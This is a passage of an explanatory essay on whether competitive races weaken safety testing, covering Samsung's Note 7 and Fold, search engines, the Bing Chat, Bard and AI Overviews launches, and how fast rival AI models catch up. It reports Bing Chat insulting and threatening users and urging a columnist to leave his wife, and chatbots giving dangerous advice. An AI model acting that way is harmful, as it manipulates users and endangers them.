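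MIT Technology Review's *Samsung Explains the Details Behind the Galaxy Note 7’s Fiery End* mentions another explanation, argued in the New York Times, that a top-down management culture left Samsung's executives too eager to meet deadlines and impress their bosses. This is compatible with the explanation that Samsung was racing Apple, since a race is more dangerous in a company where nobody wants to report a delay.

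### Certification in the maker's own laboratory

Phone makers had to test their batteries at one of 28 labs certified by CTIA to sell through the major American carriers. Samsung was the only maker using its own lab for this, according to an October 2016 Wall Street Journal report, as quoted by Gizmodo. It had done so since 2009, according to IBTimes UK's *Samsung tested Galaxy Note 7 batteries in its own lab*. Samsung said its tests had found nothing wrong with the Note 7's battery.

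Other makers relied more on outside labs. *Samsung Reportedly Self-Tested Its Galaxy Note 7 Batteries* (Toh, 2016) reports that Apple used them, while Motorola tested in its own lab and then sent the parts elsewhere for certification. Makers like in-house testing because it protects confidential information and gets products to market sooner. Both are advantages over rivals, so competition may have affected who tested the Note 7 even if it didn't shorten the tests.

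An outside lab might have caught the first fault, since the damage was in every cell that investigators examined. But CTIA's technology chief said that the program had certified more than 1,500 batteries and that this was the first problem. Outside review also didn't prevent the problem with the replacement phones, whose batteries the South Korean agency had declared safe.

When the tests took place probably mattered as much as who ran them. According to Yoon, South Korea's safety tests took place only before mass production began. A test at that stage can catch a bad design, like the pouch that was too small, but not a welding fault that appears months later at the factory. After the fires, the agency planned to test batteries with new designs every two years as well.

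Samsung's own changes went further. It introduced an eight-point battery check, made up of five stricter versions of existing tests and three new ones (Samsung, 2017). The stricter tests include X-raying batteries and taking them apart, and one of the new ones simulates ordinary use at a faster pace. So Samsung already had the kinds of test that can reveal damage inside a cell, but it hadn't applied them strictly enough. Softpedia's *Samsung emphasizes battery safety inside the Galaxy S8* (2017) reported that Samsung also launched its next major phone, the Galaxy S8, later than expected to make sure it was safe, and got outside certification for it.

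The industry as a whole moved more slowly. CTIA's program tests batteries against a standard from the engineering association IEEE. According to IEEE (2021), work on a revision was authorized in February 2018, and the new version came out in August 2021, five years after the fires. Samsung launched several more generations of phones in that time.

### The Galaxy Fold and Apple's late entries

In 2019, Samsung was racing to be the first large maker to sell a phone with a folding screen. It presented the Galaxy Fold in February, four days before Huawei presented its own folding phone, and planned to start selling the Fold on April 26 for $1,980. Samsung had used a machine to fold the phone 200,000 times.

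Days before the launch, the screens on several reviewers' phones failed. Some reviewers had peeled off a plastic layer that looked like a disposable screen protector but was part of the display. On other phones, debris had gotten under the screen. Samsung had tested one risk very thoroughly but missed others that reviewers ran into within days. It postponed the launch, changed the design and began selling the phone in September.

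That July, Koh, who still ran the phone business, admitted to the British newspaper The Independent that he had pushed the Fold through before it was ready. This is stronger evidence of haste than anything in the Note 7 reports, because it comes from the person in charge. But the Fold's failure was much less dangerous, with broken screens instead of fires, and reviewers found it before any customer had the phone.

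Huawei, the follower, then delayed its folding phone for more testing, saying it didn't want to damage its reputation. The phone went on sale in China that November. The leader's failure made the follower more careful, as can also happen with drugs.

Apple often enters a market late with a more finished product. In 2011, Google's Android software let people unlock a phone with their face, but a photograph of the owner could fool it. Apple waited until 2017 to offer face recognition. Its version measured the depth of the face, so an ordinary photograph didn't work.

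Launching later doesn't guarantee a sound product. The iPhone 6 Plus came out three years after Samsung's first Galaxy Note, and some owners found that it bent in their pockets. Apple had launched the phone even though its own tests showed it was 7.2 times as likely to bend as the iPhone 5s, according to court documents made public in 2018.

In these cases, weak testing fits better with racing to be first than with following. Samsung was trying to get ahead of a rival in both of its failures, while Huawei and Apple mostly benefited from launching later. However, both failures happened under the same phone chief, so the cause could be something about Samsung rather than racing. Apple's bending phones also show that a company can accept a known weakness without trying to be first.

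### Fast launches that went well

People look for signs of haste in a launch after it fails. Samsung also brought forward the 2015 Note, and Toh credits its earlier launches with contributing to its best quarterly profit in more than two years. The Galaxy S7 went on sale a month before a competing phone from LG. Neither the 2015 Note nor the S7 was recalled, and few people asked whether Samsung had tested them enough. The long hours before the Note 7's launch weren't entirely unusual either, since Lee and Lee note that a last-minute scramble is common.

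Suppose makers rush 50 phone launches and don't rush 50 others, and two phones in each group turn out to be dangerous. Rushing then makes no difference. But if reporters look only at the four failures, they will find two with exhausted engineers and tight deadlines, and those will make better stories. They will miss the 48 rushed launches that went well.

A proper test would need the testing time and later defect rate of every model from several makers, including models that had no major problems. Recall notices are public, but makers rarely say how long they tested a phone. Recalls over fires are also rare, so researchers would probably have to count smaller faults, such as failed screens and early repairs, to have enough cases.

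## Search engines: launches that can be changed after release

A search company can change its results for everyone within hours without first getting a regulator's approval, whereas a phone maker that discovers a dangerous fault has to recall millions of phones. Search companies therefore do much of their testing on their own users.

For years Google also had little reason to hurry, because rivals struggled to win over its users. ChatGPT threatened that position when it came out on November 30, 2022. Within ten weeks, Microsoft and Google had both presented their own chatbots, and people close to the work had warned that the chatbots weren't ready.

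### What protects a search engine

Google entered the search market after AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos, so it had no first-mover advantage. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, even Vaheesan (2026), whose institute backed the government's antitrust cases against Google, credits the company with winning the market through a clean page and excellent results.

Since then, Google has built other protection. Its ranking methods are secret, and its records of past searches and clicks help it work out which pages people want. It spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine, the one a browser or phone uses unless someone changes the setting. Many people also stay with the search engine they know.

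In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested how much defaults and habit matter. In spring 2024, they recruited American desktop users and recorded their searches through a browser extension for two months. The final sample was 1,461 people, nearly all of them Google users. The researchers randomly assigned these users to different offers.

| Offer to Google users | Bing's share of searches during or just after the offer | Bing's share near the end of the study |
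|---|---|---|
| Choose a default search engine, with no payment | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| $10 to use Bing for two days, with no later prompt to switch back | 73% | 40% |
| $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then choose again | 60% | 22% |

Letting people choose their search engine freely changed almost nothing, but having them try Bing had a considerable effect. Of the people who took $10 to switch for two weeks, a third kept Bing when they chose again, and most of those asked why said it was better than they had expected. Inattention also had an effect in the two-day group. Among those still using Bing at the end, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38 percent said they preferred it.

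Some users cared very little which engine they used, since $1 was enough to raise Bing's share to 31 percent. Others cared a lot, and even $25 left about a quarter of searches with Google. Allcott and colleagues estimate that if everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both engines were, Bing's share of the American desktop market would rise from 11 to 24 percent. Google would still have most of it. The sample consisted of paid survey takers, and habits may be stronger on phones. (Microsoft supplied data, three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has consulted for Google.)

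A company whose users are this unlikely to switch loses few of them by launching a feature some weeks late. Its cost of waiting in the launch-date formula is therefore low, so it can run long tests.

### How much the data matter

Allcott and colleagues also used Bing's records to estimate how more data would affect its search results. They followed 43,991 queries (search terms) that were new to Bing and measured how often users clicked on the top result as searches accumulated. This click rate rose by roughly the same small amount each time the number of searches doubled. They estimate that Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, and they expect this increase to have almost no effect on Bing's market share. They consider this part of the study more speculative than the experiment.

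Data seem to matter more to a very small search engine. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a German search engine, in April 2020. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results using from 0.1 to 100 percent of its user data. People then rated results for 493 queries without knowing which search engine they came from.

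Cliqz needed only about 20 percent of the data to reach its best quality on popular queries, which was similar to Google's. Quality on rare queries was much lower and was still rising when all the data was used. Each rare query came up only about once a week, but together they made up 74 percent of the traffic. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

The two studies are consistent if the returns to more data diminish, since Bing already had far more data than Cliqz. They also measured quality differently, and clicks could rise only slightly on average but more on rare queries. The leader's advantage may also depend on more than its number of searches. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found in Yahoo's records that knowing more about each user helps a search engine learn faster from all of them.

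### Did Bing copy Google?

A rival can learn from a search engine's results without knowing how it ranks them. In 2010, Google's engineers noticed that Bing was finding the right pages for odd misspellings without correcting the spelling. Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* (2011) describes the trap they set.

The engineers invented about 100 queries that almost nobody would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and forced an unrelated page to the top of Google's results for each. From December 17, about 20 of them ran these searches at home in Microsoft's browser, with two features turned on that could report their browsing to Microsoft, and clicked on the planted pages. Some of the planted pages had begun to appear on Bing by December 31, and they eventually appeared for seven to nine of the queries.

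Microsoft denied copying Google's results, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hiybbprqag* (2011). *Microsoft riled by charge Bing is a copy cat* (Chapman, 2011) reports that a Microsoft executive called the test a rigged "honeypot attack". But Microsoft said that it used browsing data from people who had opted in, as one signal among many.

The test is good evidence that Bing learned from what people clicked on at Google. It can't show how much Bing relied on those clicks, because Bing had almost no other data for an invented word. The method probably helped most with ordinary rare queries, which are also the queries for which Cliqz lacked data.

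### The case against Google

In August 2024, a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. Its exclusive default contracts had kept rivals from getting the searches and data they needed to compete.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on September 2, bars Google for six years from making exclusive contracts for its search engine, browser or AI assistants, and from tying its payments to a placement lasting more than a year. Google must share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. It must also supply them with search results and ads, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they develop their own technology. But the judge let Google keep paying for default placement, and refused to make it sell its Chrome browser or show users a choice of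 search engines.

A second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the final judgment in December, explains that AI companies can be among the competitors that benefit, and that competitors must requalify every year. The judge expected OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to requalify as easily as Microsoft.

The field experiment suggests that these remedies will do little for Bing. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a choice screen would raise Bing's share by 1.3 percentage points and data sharing by almost nothing, while making Bing the default everywhere would raise it by 39 points. But that default would leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would stay with a search engine they liked less. The shared data could be more useful to a small newcomer like Cliqz.

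Both sides have appealed, so the remedies could still change. The government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google wants it to throw out the verdict. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026.

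### Testing on live users

Search companies usually test a change on stored queries and with paid raters before trying it on the public. Then they give the new version to a small random group of users and compare them with a group that still has the old one. If clicks or other measures get worse, they withdraw the change. By its own count, Google ran almost 17,000 of these live experiments in 2023 and made nearly 4,800 changes to search.

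Klein and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 2.3 million users at a smaller Chinese search engine, which had been using data from the market leader to suggest searches. When the company removed the leader's data for some users, their clicks on the suggestions fell by 4.6 percent.

Live tests are very good at catching small faults that affect many people. Suppose a search engine handles 100 million searches a day and tries a change on 1 percent of its users for ten days. The test produces 10 million searches to compare with 10 million from a control group. If the change lowers the click rate from 30 to 29.9 percent, the test group makes 10,000 fewer clicks. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2,000, assuming the searches are independent.

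Now suppose the change also produces dangerous medical advice in one search per million. The test group would get about ten such answers, far too few to affect the click rate, so somebody would have to read the answers to find the dangerous ones. After a full launch, the same fault would produce about 100 a day.

### What clicks don't measure

A click shows only that a result looked useful. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) discusses a method that counts a search as successful if the user clicks on a result and doesn't come back. That user may have given up. An AI answer makes this problem worse, because a person who believes a false answer also stops searching. If the answer was about medicine, the harm may appear weeks later in hospital records that the search company doesn't see, and withdrawing the change then helps only future users.

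*A Framework for Evaluating the Retrieval Effectiveness of Search Engines* (2015) points out that click data is also weak because users see only a small part of the list of results. Clicks therefore provide no information about good pages further down, and the pages already at the top collect still more clicks.

Some measures can improve when the product gets worse. Allcott and colleagues secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page for some people who switched to Bing. Clicks on the top result fell from about 24 percent of searches to 8 percent, so a click test would have caught the problem immediately. But clicks on ads roughly doubled, from 1.7 to 3.6 percent. Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

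In 2012, Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described a bug that had given a test group on Bing very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent, because people had to search again and clicked on more ads. A company that judged the change by revenue would therefore have kept the poorer results.

A search engine's tests leave out people who don't use it, including anyone falsely accused in an AI answer and website owners who depend on search for visitors. *An engine not a camera* (2024) reports experiments in which outside researchers rearranged Google's results in people's browsers and measured how clicks moved between positions. A new layout can therefore please users while taking visitors away from sites whose owners have no say in it.

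### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft presented Bing Chat on February 7, 2023, and gradually let people in from a waiting list. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March. Microsoft had a lot to gain from expanding its small search business. It told investors that each extra percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Under the launch-date formula, a firm in that position tests for less time.

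Microsoft said it had tested the chatbot extensively, including with people who tried to make it misbehave. It had also been testing chatbots named Sydney in India since late 2020. In November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney was rude and wouldn't accept correction. Microsoft later said those tests had used earlier models, so the complaint may not have been a clear warning about the new one. But in 2024 it acknowledged to The New York Times that it had also run small tests with an early version of GPT-4, without prior review by the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

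The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to move more slowly because reducing the wrong and strange answers might take time, but Microsoft went ahead.

Within days, Bing Chat was insulting and threatening some users. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and that it hadn't fully expected people to use the chatbot for general conversation. On February 17, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day.

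Microsoft made the repair in ten days by restricting the product rather than correcting the model. It relaxed the limits in steps over the following months, opened the chatbot to everyone in May, and renamed it Copilot that November.

### Bard, February and March 2023

Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it to the general public. In December 2022, according to CNBC, Google's AI chief Jeff Dean told staff that the company had to be more careful than a small startup because it had more reputation to lose. By then, The New York Times reported, managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT.

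On February 6, 2023, the day before Microsoft's event, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. At first it was open only to selected testers. An advertisement showed Bard claiming that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had taken that picture in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on February 8, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Google replied that the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was starting that week.

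Google then asked its employees to spend a few hours each testing Bard. Bloomberg reported in April that one had called it "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Others had found that its advice on landing a plane would cause a crash and its answers about scuba diving could get people killed. Two reviewers recommended against the launch, but according to Bloomberg, the head of Google's responsible-innovation team overruled their risk assessment. She said she had added risks to the assessment and passed it to senior managers, who decided that a limited experimental launch was acceptable.

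Bard opened to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21, with a waiting list and a warning that it could make mistakes. Google updated it repeatedly, moved it to a stronger model that spring, and renamed it Gemini in February 2024.

Of the three launches, Bard's is the best evidence that a close rival can weaken safety testing. Google held back a chatbot for well over a year, then announced Bard within ten weeks of a rival's launch. Managers went ahead despite objections from people whose job was to assess the risks. But the technology had also improved in the meantime, and Google spent six more weeks testing Bard before opening it to the public.

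Google may have overestimated the danger of being late, as the structural biologists did. At the antitrust trial that began in September 2023, no witness testified that AI products were a near-term threat to search engines. The court found two years later that no existing rival had taken market share from Google in search, although tens of millions of people were by then using chatbots to look things up. But Google may have kept its share because it responded quickly.

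### AI Overviews, May 2024

Google tested its next product, AI Overviews, for much longer than it had tested Bard. AI Overviews shows AI-written answers above the ordinary search results. Google had offered an earlier version to volunteers since May 2023, and said it had also red-teamed the product and tested it on a share of its search traffic. It launched AI Overviews for everyone in the United States on May 14, 2024. No internal protest like the one over Bard became widely known.

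Users soon found an overview that recommended putting glue in pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, based on an old Reddit joke. Another, drawn from the satirical newspaper The Onion, said that people should eat at least one small rock a day. Some of the other screenshots that spread online were fake.

Google's head of search, Liz Reid, explained on May 30 that before the screenshots appeared, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat. A year of typical searches could easily miss that question. Reid wrote that Google had made more than a dozen technical improvements, including changes to make AI Overviews appear less often for nonsensical questions, use less satire, and rely less on forum posts that could mislead. The repair took about two weeks, and this time Google changed how the product chose its sources and when it appeared.

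AI Overviews are still part of Google Search and had more than two billion monthly users by mid-2025. In January 2026, The Guardian reported that an overview had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, the opposite of what specialists recommend. After the newspaper's investigation, Google removed the overviews for some questions about liver tests. Such errors are harder to find than advice to eat rocks, because a patient who gets plausible advice about diet has little reason to search again or complain.

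## How quickly AI models are copied and what a lead is worth

Search users rarely leave Google, so the company could take its time testing products until ChatGPT appeared. AI developers have less protection from rivals. In 2026, the company with the highest-scoring model has stayed ahead for between a few days and about three months. Models that anyone can download have typically matched the top model two to six months later. The closest rivals caught up mainly by developing their own models in parallel, and in that kind of competition each week of testing puts a company at the greatest disadvantage. But a lead this short probably earns less than the companies' enormous revenues suggest.

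### What protects an AI model

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's framework to AI in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024). They thought patents offered little protection. Google researchers had described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a freely available 2017 paper. Much AI research is also too abstract to patent, and the field moves faster than patent offices.

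They saw more protection in secrecy. A developer can keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own servers and say little about the training data. Much of the skill of training a model is also a craft that people learn by trial and error, so a rival can't get it from a textbook. But Azoulay and colleagues didn't expect secrecy to keep capable rivals out for long. They expected a few large companies to dominate anyway, because those companies control the complementary assets. They listed six:

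- computing power for training
- the systems for running a model for millions of users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks
- private training data
- feedback from users

Newcomers would mostly have to build applications on top of other companies' models, unless a "rogue" giant such as Meta gave its own away.

About half of this has come true. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models held the top four places on a widely used index on September 1, 2026. But open-weight models held the next four, and young Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai now train models close to the best. They have largely taken over the role that the paper gave to Meta. When Meta released its new model Muse Spark in April 2026, customers could use it only on Meta's servers. (By November there was also a model called Muse Spark Open, so Meta doesn't seem to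 have given up on openness.)

### How know-how gets out

Leading developers now publish much less than Google did in 2017. OpenAI left the design of GPT-4 out of its 2023 technical report, citing competition as well as safety. Followers have more reason to publish because openness attracts users and researchers. Their papers also help other followers.

Staff take knowledge with them when they leave, and California, where most of the leading American developers are based, refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new lab, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. Meta released its Muse Spark model about nine months later. It scores 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.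 The best models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had on sale by then score between 155 and 158. Meta also spent heavily on computing power, so the new staff were not the only reason for the model's performance.

Weights can also leak. In early 2023, Meta offered its Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. Azoulay and colleagues calculate that by the end of that year, 30 percent of the language models from startups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. But a free model that is somewhat worse takes away only part of the market. Azoulay and colleagues point out that customers still adopted the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google despite the leak.

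As in other industries, a rival also saves time simply by knowing that something works.

For safety testing, the important difference between these channels is when the rival can start.

| Channel | When a rival can start | Does testing before launch shorten the lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel development | It already has | Yes |
| Staff who move | At any time | Yes, if they leave before launch |
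| Published methods | When the paper comes out | Only if the paper comes out before the model |
| Knowing that something works | At the first announcement or leak | Only if the news gets out before launch |
| Training on the model's outputs | When the rival gets access, usually at launch | No, because testing delays the rival too |
| Building on open weights | When the weights become public | No, for the same reason |

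### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which the big American developers forbid in their terms of service.

In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek replied in the version of its R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025. It said it hadn't deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI made a similar accusation in February 2026, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Both companies' accounts could be true, and outsiders can't check either without their records.

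In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and technical data that matched particular employees.

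These numbers suggest very different degrees of copying. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that about 800,000 examples, most generated with R1, were enough to turn much smaller models into good reasoners. The alleged totals are about four times that for Moonshot, sixteen times for MiniMax, and less than a fifth for DeepSeek. An exchange isn't necessarily a usable training example, and in some of DeepSeek's, Claude graded answers instead of writing them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have helped with a few skills but can hardly explain a whole model.

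Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion because it supports American limits on selling advanced chips to China. It argues that the Chinese companies' progress depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models. If so, that progress doesn't show that the limits have failed. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Critics also noted that the accusers had trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books.

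Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data for distillation, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model. So a distiller can start almost immediately after a launch, but usually not before. Longer tests before launch would delay the distiller too, so fear of distillation is a poor reason to shorten them.

Distillation may be a better reason to worry about what happens after a model launches. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so careful testing of the original may do little to make the copy safe.

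### From o1 to R1

The most famous case of catching up in AI shows how hard it is to tell copying from parallel development. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with open weights on January 20, 2025, 130 days after the preview and 46 days after the full version of o1.

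DeepSeek certainly learned something from OpenAI. When OpenAI announced o1, it revealed that scores kept rising when the model had more time to think, and that it had achieved this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. DeepSeek released a preview of its own model 69 days later. Moonshot announced a comparable model on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, which suggests that several companies had used the information in OpenAI's announcement.

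But in February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had already published a paper on mathematical reasoning with the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1. OpenAI also showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason, which made the reasoning, o1's most valuable part, much harder to copy by distillation. DeepSeek seems to have combined its own earlier work with the knowledge that the approach would work. It may also have used some of OpenAI's outputs, but they probably weren't the main reason for its speed.

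Mansfield's figures on imitation measure time from the start of the imitator's research, so they are not directly comparable with the 130-day lead that OpenAI had on the market. By Mansfield's measure, DeepSeek took at least eleven months.

### Leads among the closed models

The leading AI companies overtake each other with small improvements. According to ProPakistani, a news site, Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch AI's index in June 2026 with a score of 161, one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. It was the first Anthropic model to lead since June 2024. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI had led for about three months, since releasing GPT-5.4 Pro in early March.

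Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Two days later, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published its results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch later raised Astra's score to 169.

Astra led for about two months. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 on November 9, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 17, and Epoch found the two models roughly level, which ended Anthropic's clear lead after eight days.

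Nobody can train and launch a model like this in eight days, so OpenAI must have been working on GPT-6.2 well before it could see Fable 5.2. The same is true of the two days in September. These companies are running similar projects at the same time, not copying finished products, and any one of them could have launched first.

Which model ranks first also depends on who measures it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) still placed GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2. But in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design, finance and law, though they found it weak at software engineering. In September, Artificial Analysis had placed Fable 5.1 five points above GPT-6 Astra, while Epoch had Astra ahead. For a customer who cares about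 one kind of work, one model may be several months ahead even when the two are tied on the index.

### How far behind are the open models?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a public closed model first reached a score to when each major open-weight model with the same score had its weights released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The earlier Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December. R1's 130-day lag comes from the same list.

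A lag like this grows by a day every day until the next open release. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. Moonshot had launched it on October 23, before publishing the weights, so customers who didn't need the weights could buy a comparable model after 52 days.

The method can make followers look faster than they are. It puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. But a model that scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o's predecessors, and well below GPT-4o, would also be measured from that date, because GPT-4o was the first closed model to reach its score. In a comparison by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

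Other measures mostly give a longer lag.

| What researchers compared | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|
| Epoch's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of the tasks a model can handle (Mozilla) | about 4.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Cyber abilities (Barry) | 6–7 months |

The two rows on public and private benchmarks come from the online analysis *How far behind are open models?* The difference between them is probably the best reason not to take the shortest lags at face value. Developers can train toward a public test, even unintentionally, so a private test is a better measure of how a model handles unfamiliar problems. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. Epoch AI earlier estimated an average lag of three months, and its newer estimate is four. So there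 is no sign that open models are steadily catching up, but they aren't falling far behind either.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, reports a longer lag in cyber abilities, which affects security as well as profit. The lag is roughly the time defenders have before anyone can download abilities that the leaders still control. The best open model on that measure was Z.ai's GLM 5.3. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

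These figures cover only public models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lead in technology could be longer than the lead on the market.

### What holds a lead

Computing power is the hardest asset for followers to replace. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the leaders. Matching a level of performance usually takes less computing power than reaching it first, so a chip shortage makes it harder for a company to take the lead than to follow.

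Among the American companies, computing power is less exclusive than Azoulay and colleagues feared. Anthropic has agreed to use capacity from SpaceX, which has its own AI division. In Teece's terms, computing power is partly a generic asset, since a developer with enough money can rent it even from a rival. But Anthropic blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for most of its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

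Companies that already have customers have an advantage in distributing new models. Google can put a new model into its search engine, Microsoft can put one into its office software, and OpenAI can offer one to ChatGPT's very large audience. AI developers also increasingly sell a model together with the tool for using it. When Artificial Analysis compared models on programming, it ran OpenAI's in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code and Meta's in Muse Code. If a company's programmers have built their routines around one of these tools, switching means changing those routines as well as the code.

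User feedback could become another advantage. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that closed labs may pull ahead in some areas by training directly on what their users do. A developer that only publishes weights doesn't see most of this data. But the advantage may be small, since in search, Google's much larger store of data would barely improve Bing's results.

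Safety work is unusual on Azoulay and colleagues' list because a hurried company might cut it. They argue that a company with proven safety systems may find it easier to satisfy regulators and win the public's trust. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic says allow it to sell the model to everyone. Mythos is only for approved organizations. Without safeguards it trusted, Anthropic would have had a much smaller market for the same model.

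### What customers pay for the best model

Followers earn little, which is the clearest sign that being ahead pays. Tech Policy Press quotes Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4 percent of the revenue. Closed models therefore earn about twelve times as much as open models for the same amount of work. That ratio overstates what a lead is worth, because many companies run open models on their own machines without paying the developer, and because closed models probably do more of the difficult work.

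The premium is smaller at list prices. Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader at 60 percent of its price, and two points behind Fable 5 at 30 percent of its price. According to an article on Interconnects, both kinds of model sell because many people still pay for the most capable one, while the cost of a given task drops sharply once an open model can do it.

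The price premium on a leading model doesn't last. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI launched the model in September at $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. It matched Anthropic's Fable 5 in programming 86 days after Fable 5 came out, at less than half the cost per task. In November, Anthropic lowered its price to $8 and $40 with Fable 5.2, and eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price.

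OpenAI also undercut its own GPT-6 Astra within eleven weeks. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored about as well on Artificial Analysis' main index, at about 15 percent of the cost per task. If the price of that level of ability fell steadily, it dropped by about 16 percent a week and would have halved during four weeks of extra testing, before the model earned anything. One pair of models is weak evidence, but models are overtaken quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models on Epoch's index when it came out in November 2025 and has since fallen to 61st of 240, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*.

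### An estimate of what a few days' lead earns

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter, and The Wall Street Journal put the company's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November.

This revenue did not closely follow the lead on the indexes. The growth rates in Anthropic's filing imply that its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, but it took the lead on Epoch's index only in June, when most of the second quarter was over. OpenAI led from early September until November 9, yet its annualized revenue hardly moved in October and November. A lead in one valuable task may matter more than the overall score. When GPT-6 Astra led the general index, Fable 5.1 was still ahead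 of it on software engineering, by 167 to 164, and programming is a large part of Anthropic's business.

Customers also change suppliers less often than model rankings change. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 11 percent of companies had switched suppliers in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier.

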